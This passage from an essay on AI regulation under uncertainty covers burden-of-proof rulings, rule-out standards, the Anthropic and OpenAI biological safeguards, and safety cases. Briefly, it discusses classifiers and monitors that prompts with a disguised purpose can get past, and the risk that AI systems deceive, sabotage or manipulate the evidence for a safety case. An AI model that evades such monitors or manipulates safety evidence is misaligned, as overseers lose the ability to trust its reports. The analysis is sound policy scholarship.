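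The position is least helpful if the harm comes before the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues give no rule for that case, and their report takes no side on any particular law. Suppose a disclosure law needs two years to produce useful data, and lawmakers need another two to act on it. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $50 million a year and halve the expected loss from a $10 billion harm. If the yearly probability of the harm is really 3%, four years without safeguards cost society a net $400 million. If it is 0.1%, four years of safeguards cost $180 million more than they save. Lawmakers who wait for better evidence risk the first loss to avoid the second, even if they say they have not decided yet. They could reduce both by adopting a precaution that expires unless new evidence supports it.

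California has in effect tried the middle position, since SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. But state officials concluded the law did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach. A law meant to gather evidence can fail in the same way as a ban if it requires proof of serious danger before anyone has to report.

### Two courts on unproven danger

Judges have faced the same dispute over chemicals and antibiotics. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Scientists knew that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher levels, but OSHA had little evidence about exposure at ten parts per million. It relied on the assumption that no level of a carcinogen is safe.

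In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. According to Justice John Paul Stevens's leading opinion, OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers exposed to a "significant risk". Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death.

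The agency had the burden of showing that a significant risk was more likely than not. But it did not need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific opinion supported them. Stevens applied the ordinary civil standard to a claim about the size of a risk, and did not require proof that anyone had died from benzene at ten parts per million.

The decision also shows that such a rule can delay protection. OSHA did the missing analysis and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987. It estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, 95 times the risk in Stevens's petrol example. Justice Thurgood Marshall had warned in his dissent that the ruling would make workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

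The European case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed growth. The EU had banned this use because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from livestock to people and make related medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this was happening, and the EU's own scientific committee had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban and lost.

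The Court of First Instance held that the EU did not have to wait for the harm to occur or for conclusive proof that the risk was real. But it could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a scientifically unverified conjecture. The authorities needed a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allowed, and the available data had to adequately support the suspicion. They could depart from their own committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality.

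In practice, the two decisions differ mainly over dangers that scientists have good reason to suspect but cannot measure. Europe can act on them, but an American agency bound by the benzene decision may have difficulty doing so because it must show that the risk is large enough to be significant.

Stevens's numbers also fit AI badly because they measure the risk to one exposed person. Suppose a model creates a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year, but spread over eight billion people, it adds only about one chance in eight million to each person's yearly risk of dying. A regulator who copied the benzene test and still measured risk per person would dismiss this danger.

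Neither decision would have stopped California from passing SB 1047. The benzene ruling interpreted the statute that gave OSHA its powers, and a state legislature doesn't have to make such a finding before it passes a law. The members of Congress were making a political demand when they asked for a sound evidentiary basis.

The *Pfizer* decision helps in judging that demand because it separates two things they both called "hypothetical". A harm can be hypothetical because it has not happened yet, which is true of every potential risk, or because no scientific evidence supports the fear of it. Only the lack of evidence is a good reason not to act. In 2024 the fear of AI-assisted biological weapons had some support from expert testing, although the first controlled trials had found no significant effect. Under the *Pfizer* test, that was probably enough to allow duties to test and report, but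 a ban on releasing a model would have been much harder to defend.

By the autumn of 2026, the danger that AI agents would hack real companies without permission was no longer hypothetical in either sense. There was more evidence for the biological danger than in 2024, mostly from tests of models' biological knowledge, but Active Site's laboratory trial had again found no significant benefit for novices. An agency that had to meet the benzene test would still struggle to show how large the biological risk is.

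## Requiring developers to show that a danger is absent

An agency bound by the benzene decision must show that a risk is significant before it can act, so it can do nothing when evidence is limited. A rule-out standard instead requires the developer to show that a danger is absent, so limited evidence leads to more safeguards.

Suppose developers test ten new models. The tests show that three are safe and one is dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other six. If the regulator has the burden of proof, only the model shown to be dangerous gets extra safeguards, whereas if developers have it, the six unresolved models get them too. If exactly one of those six is dangerous, putting the burden on developers adds safeguards to a dangerous model that would otherwise lack them, but also to five harmless ones.

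Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of the precaution. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $50 million and halved the expected loss from a $10 billion harm. If the dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing that harm, safeguards on all six unresolved models cost $300 million and reduce the expected loss by $500 million. But if withholding a model costs $500 million, withholding all six costs $3 billion and avoids an expected loss of only $1 billion.

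Drug approval shows how this default can help when nobody knows what the danger is. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved it. She did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects, which doctors recognised only in late 1961.

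But a model, unlike a pill, can do more after testing if someone gives it better tools. Kelsey also didn't work for the manufacturer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI each judged their own evidence when they applied a rule-out standard to new models in 2025.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

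To make this case, Anthropic had to map the likely routes to harm and argue that it had not missed a serious one. It needed strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and it had to try to draw those skills out of a version without safety training, with the resources an attacker would have. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. Anthropic warned in a footnote that, for a long time, it might be unable to show that models were close to a threshold but also unable to rule out the risk.

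That time came quickly. In February 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below its threshold for helping novices with biological and other weapons. Three months later, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on proxy tests for weapons work, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside red-teamers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any other model they had tested. The small uplift trial described earlier gave similar evidence.

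None of this showed that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 4, but Anthropic could not exclude the possibility, so it released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it at the lower level. The rule therefore still led to different safeguards for the two models.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of content. At first they blocked only content about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding jailbreaks and let vetted customers apply for exemptions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that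 Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Further testing left the level of risk unclear. In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promised to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

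Doubt has had a different effect at the next threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that the conclusion rested mostly on the model's poor strategic judgement and poor ideas in exercises with human testers. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough from the next threshold, and Anthropic would have had trouble showing this with a judgement so unclear.

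Something similar happened with the threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one in its new policy. GovAI points out that Anthropic also dropped its promise that, if it reached the old threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

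GovAI also reports Anthropic's own explanation that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A company that sets its own burden of proof can lower it when it becomes hard to meet, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments.

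### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks, had mixed results on biology tests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions, though all the models beat the human average of 40%. It was the best of OpenAI's models at correcting errors in laboratory procedures, but it scored below the median expert. On a test of tacit knowledge, every model beat the 80th percentile of experts, but none beat the experts' consensus answers.

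SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. But because SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, the gap looks larger than it would on a fair sample. During other tests, the agent stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds, apparently because the product had changed. Its low scores on those tests therefore did little to show that a danger was absent.

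Seven outside experts then each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safety training. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. Less experienced people would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI concluded that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. It treated the agent as High anyway, because its previous models had been close to that capability and several small improvements could add up to a large one. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

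The safeguards came in layers. The trained model responded safely to 87.9% of the hardest prompts that expert red-teamers had written. A fast classifier picked out 96.0% of conversations about biology, and a slower model that examined those conversations caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a difficult test set. If these rates applied to the same requests and the layers failed independently, a dangerous answer would reach the user

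0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) = 2.4% of the time.

The true figure could be higher, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the monitors. About 35% of what the slower monitor flagged in its test set was harmless, so the safeguards also blocked some legitimate work.

OpenAI nevertheless claimed that, with these safeguards, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. The results show only that causing such harm would be much harder. OpenAI also claimed that it would detect misuse and respond before severe harm occurred. This is more plausible, because OpenAI expected an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own security standard for High models, and that outsiders could hardly have disproved a claim that it had.

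OpenAI has continued to take a precautionary approach to biology. It used almost the same words about the reasoning version of GPT-5, and its biological rating of GPT-6 Astra was still precautionary 14 months after the release of ChatGPT agent.

Doubts about Astra's hacking ability ended much sooner. Less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical threshold, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed it. Testers could let the model attack real software and see whether it got in, whereas nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a model can start an epidemic. A rule-out standard works best as a temporary measure while a decisive test is under way, and biology does not yet have such a test.

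### What goes into a safety case

A safety case makes a rule-out standard concrete. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. A good safety case states a claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind each step and any remaining doubts. Here is a short one, with invented details, for a model that might help criminals attack hospitals.

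| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For the next six months, the model will not make it significantly easier for criminals without hacking skills to shut down a hospital's computers |
| Argument | Every realistic route requires spreading from one machine through a defended network; these criminals cannot do that, and neither can the model |
| Evidence | A version without safety training failed in all 300 attempts on copies of hospital networks |
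| Open doubts | There may be another route; the copies may be unlike real networks; the testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability; new tools may improve it |

By the rule of three, the 300 failures put the model's success rate below about 1%. But that only helps if the doubts come to nothing. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that there is no other route, 95% sure that the copies are realistic, 90% sure of its testers and 90% sure that no new tool will matter within six months. If these are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

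0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 73%.

The argument therefore has a 27% chance of failing somewhere, even though each step looks solid. An attack is much less likely than that, because a failed argument would not make one certain. If failure would mean a 3% chance of a $10 billion harm, the doubts add about 0.8 percentage points to *p*, just below the 1% threshold in the earlier example. A critic who is only 70% sure of the testers would get about 1.3%, which is above the threshold, and would want more safeguards. Because the developer has written down its doubts, the two can see that they disagree about the testers and look for evidence on that point.

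### When the model gains the ability

An argument from inability goes out of date. Suppose the developer decided beforehand that a 5% success rate by the model would be too high, and that better tools and further training double the rate every three months. Starting from 1%, the rate reaches 4% after six months and passes 5% after about seven. A case that expires after six months would lapse just before the rate passes the limit, but a case that lasts a year would still be in force months afterward.

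Suppose the developer's next model succeeds in 60 of the 300 attempts. Better testing can no longer show that the model lacks the ability, so the developer has to argue that criminals cannot get the model to use it for them. The developer needs evidence that the model refuses, that monitors catch people who keep trying, that the company bans them before they succeed, and that nobody can steal the weights.

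In its current policy, Anthropic expects the same progression for sabotage by AI systems. The case for safety may at first be simple and rely heavily on what a model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably need monitoring, limits on the model's access, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive people. Anthropic adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety case, reviewers must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

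Arguments that rely on safeguards are more fragile in one respect than arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a company has to keep its safeguards working every day. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed. It then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Any safety case that relied on those classifiers was partly wrong for most of a year, and its readers could not have known.

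Developers of open models may be unable to argue that safeguards control the danger. Anthropic warned in its 2025 policy that if a developer releases a model's weights, the model's safeguards may fail red-teaming because users can probably remove them easily. Once an open model has a dangerous ability, a strict rule-out standard amounts to a ban on releasing it.

### Europe's acceptance test

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise something close to a safety case for each model with systemic risk. They must set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them to every systemic risk they identify, and go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The judgement must include a safety margin that allows for gains in ability after the assessment, tests that understate ability, and safeguards that fail or that people get around.

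In the hospital example, suppose the developer's past tests measured only half of the model's true success rate, and that rate could quadruple before the next assessment. To keep the true rate below 5%, the measured rate has to be below 5% ÷ (2 × 4), or 0.625%. The bound of 1% is then too high, and the model would have to fail about 480 times in a row instead of 300.

The company sends its justification to the AI Office in a Model Report, along with the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. Naming those conditions in advance makes it harder for the company to dismiss them if they occur. It must update the report if it has reason to think something has materially undermined the justification, and generally every six months for its most capable models.

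However, the Code sets no minimum size for the margin, and the developer chooses the criteria. A developer that tolerated a 20% success rate could add a generous margin and still accept far more risk than a strict competitor that added no margin. The AI Office can question such a choice, but the public generally sees at most a summary of the report.

### Can anyone prove that a danger is absent?

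Nobody can strictly prove that a danger is absent, because no number of failed attempts shows that the success rate is zero. In its 2025 footnote, Anthropic wrote of ruling out risk "to our satisfaction", which gives outsiders no standard to apply. As with uplift trials, a usable rule has to state how large a danger the developer must rule out and with what confidence.

Without such a figure, a precaution may stay in place indefinitely. Neither company has publicly shown that its leading models are safe without the biological safeguards it adopted in 2025. This matters little if the safeguards impose little burden, and Anthropic expected its classifiers' false alarms to affect only a narrow range of use. But the burden can be heavier. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate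 work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

The opposite danger is that the safety case becomes a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. They had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and an independent adviser had signed off the case.

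AI developers face a similar temptation. Once a company has trained an expensive model and announced its release, it will find it easier to look for reasons the model is safe than reasons it isn't. The company also knows its own tests best, so it can most easily leave out the awkward ones. GovAI describes Anthropic as effectively "grading its own homework", because the company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

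### The cost to smaller developers

Much of the cost of a safety case is fixed. If the tests, specialists and outside reviewers cost $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of it on the case. A developer with $50 million spends 20%, for a model that may be much less dangerous.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. Anthropic similarly recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and letting one analysis cover a broad category of models. But a small company can still make a dangerous model, for instance by distilling a larger one. An exemption based on a model's abilities would therefore be safer than one based on revenue. A cheap preliminary test could keep this approach affordable, because a company whose model fails at tasks far easier than the dangerous one could stop testing there.

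### Graded safeguards, auditors and expiry dates

A rule-out standard is easiest to defend when the action it triggers is modest. A developer that cannot exclude a danger might have to monitor use, protect the weights and run more tests, but withholding the model for months would require positive evidence of danger. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with Astra, though it also slowed development while it was still unsure of the danger, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such graded rules remain voluntary in the United States. State laws there require large developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but not to treat a model as dangerous when tests are inconclusive.

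Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports the claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, described earlier, concluded that it did not. But Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk reports only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic also promises a roughly annual third-party check, but only of whether the company followed its procedures.

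Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Developers will release many more models before the first audits are due. An auditor who only checks compliance would approve a developer that follows its framework perfectly but relies on a weak test. The Nimrod's adviser shows that approval from outside the company isn't enough either. Auditors need access to the raw results, including those from tests the developer left out, and permission to publish a finding that the developer's case fails.

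Expiry dates address arguments that were sound when the developer made them but may no longer hold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required yearly re-approval of ASL-3 safeguards, and its current policy commits the company to a new risk report every three to six months. The EU Code has similar six-month updates. But neither the current policy nor the Code automatically tightens a model's safeguards when a report is late. Aviation authorities ground an aircraft when its certificate lapses. The equivalent for a frontier model would be to restore the stricter safeguards until the developer renews its case, so that a missed deadline counts against the developer just as a missing test does.
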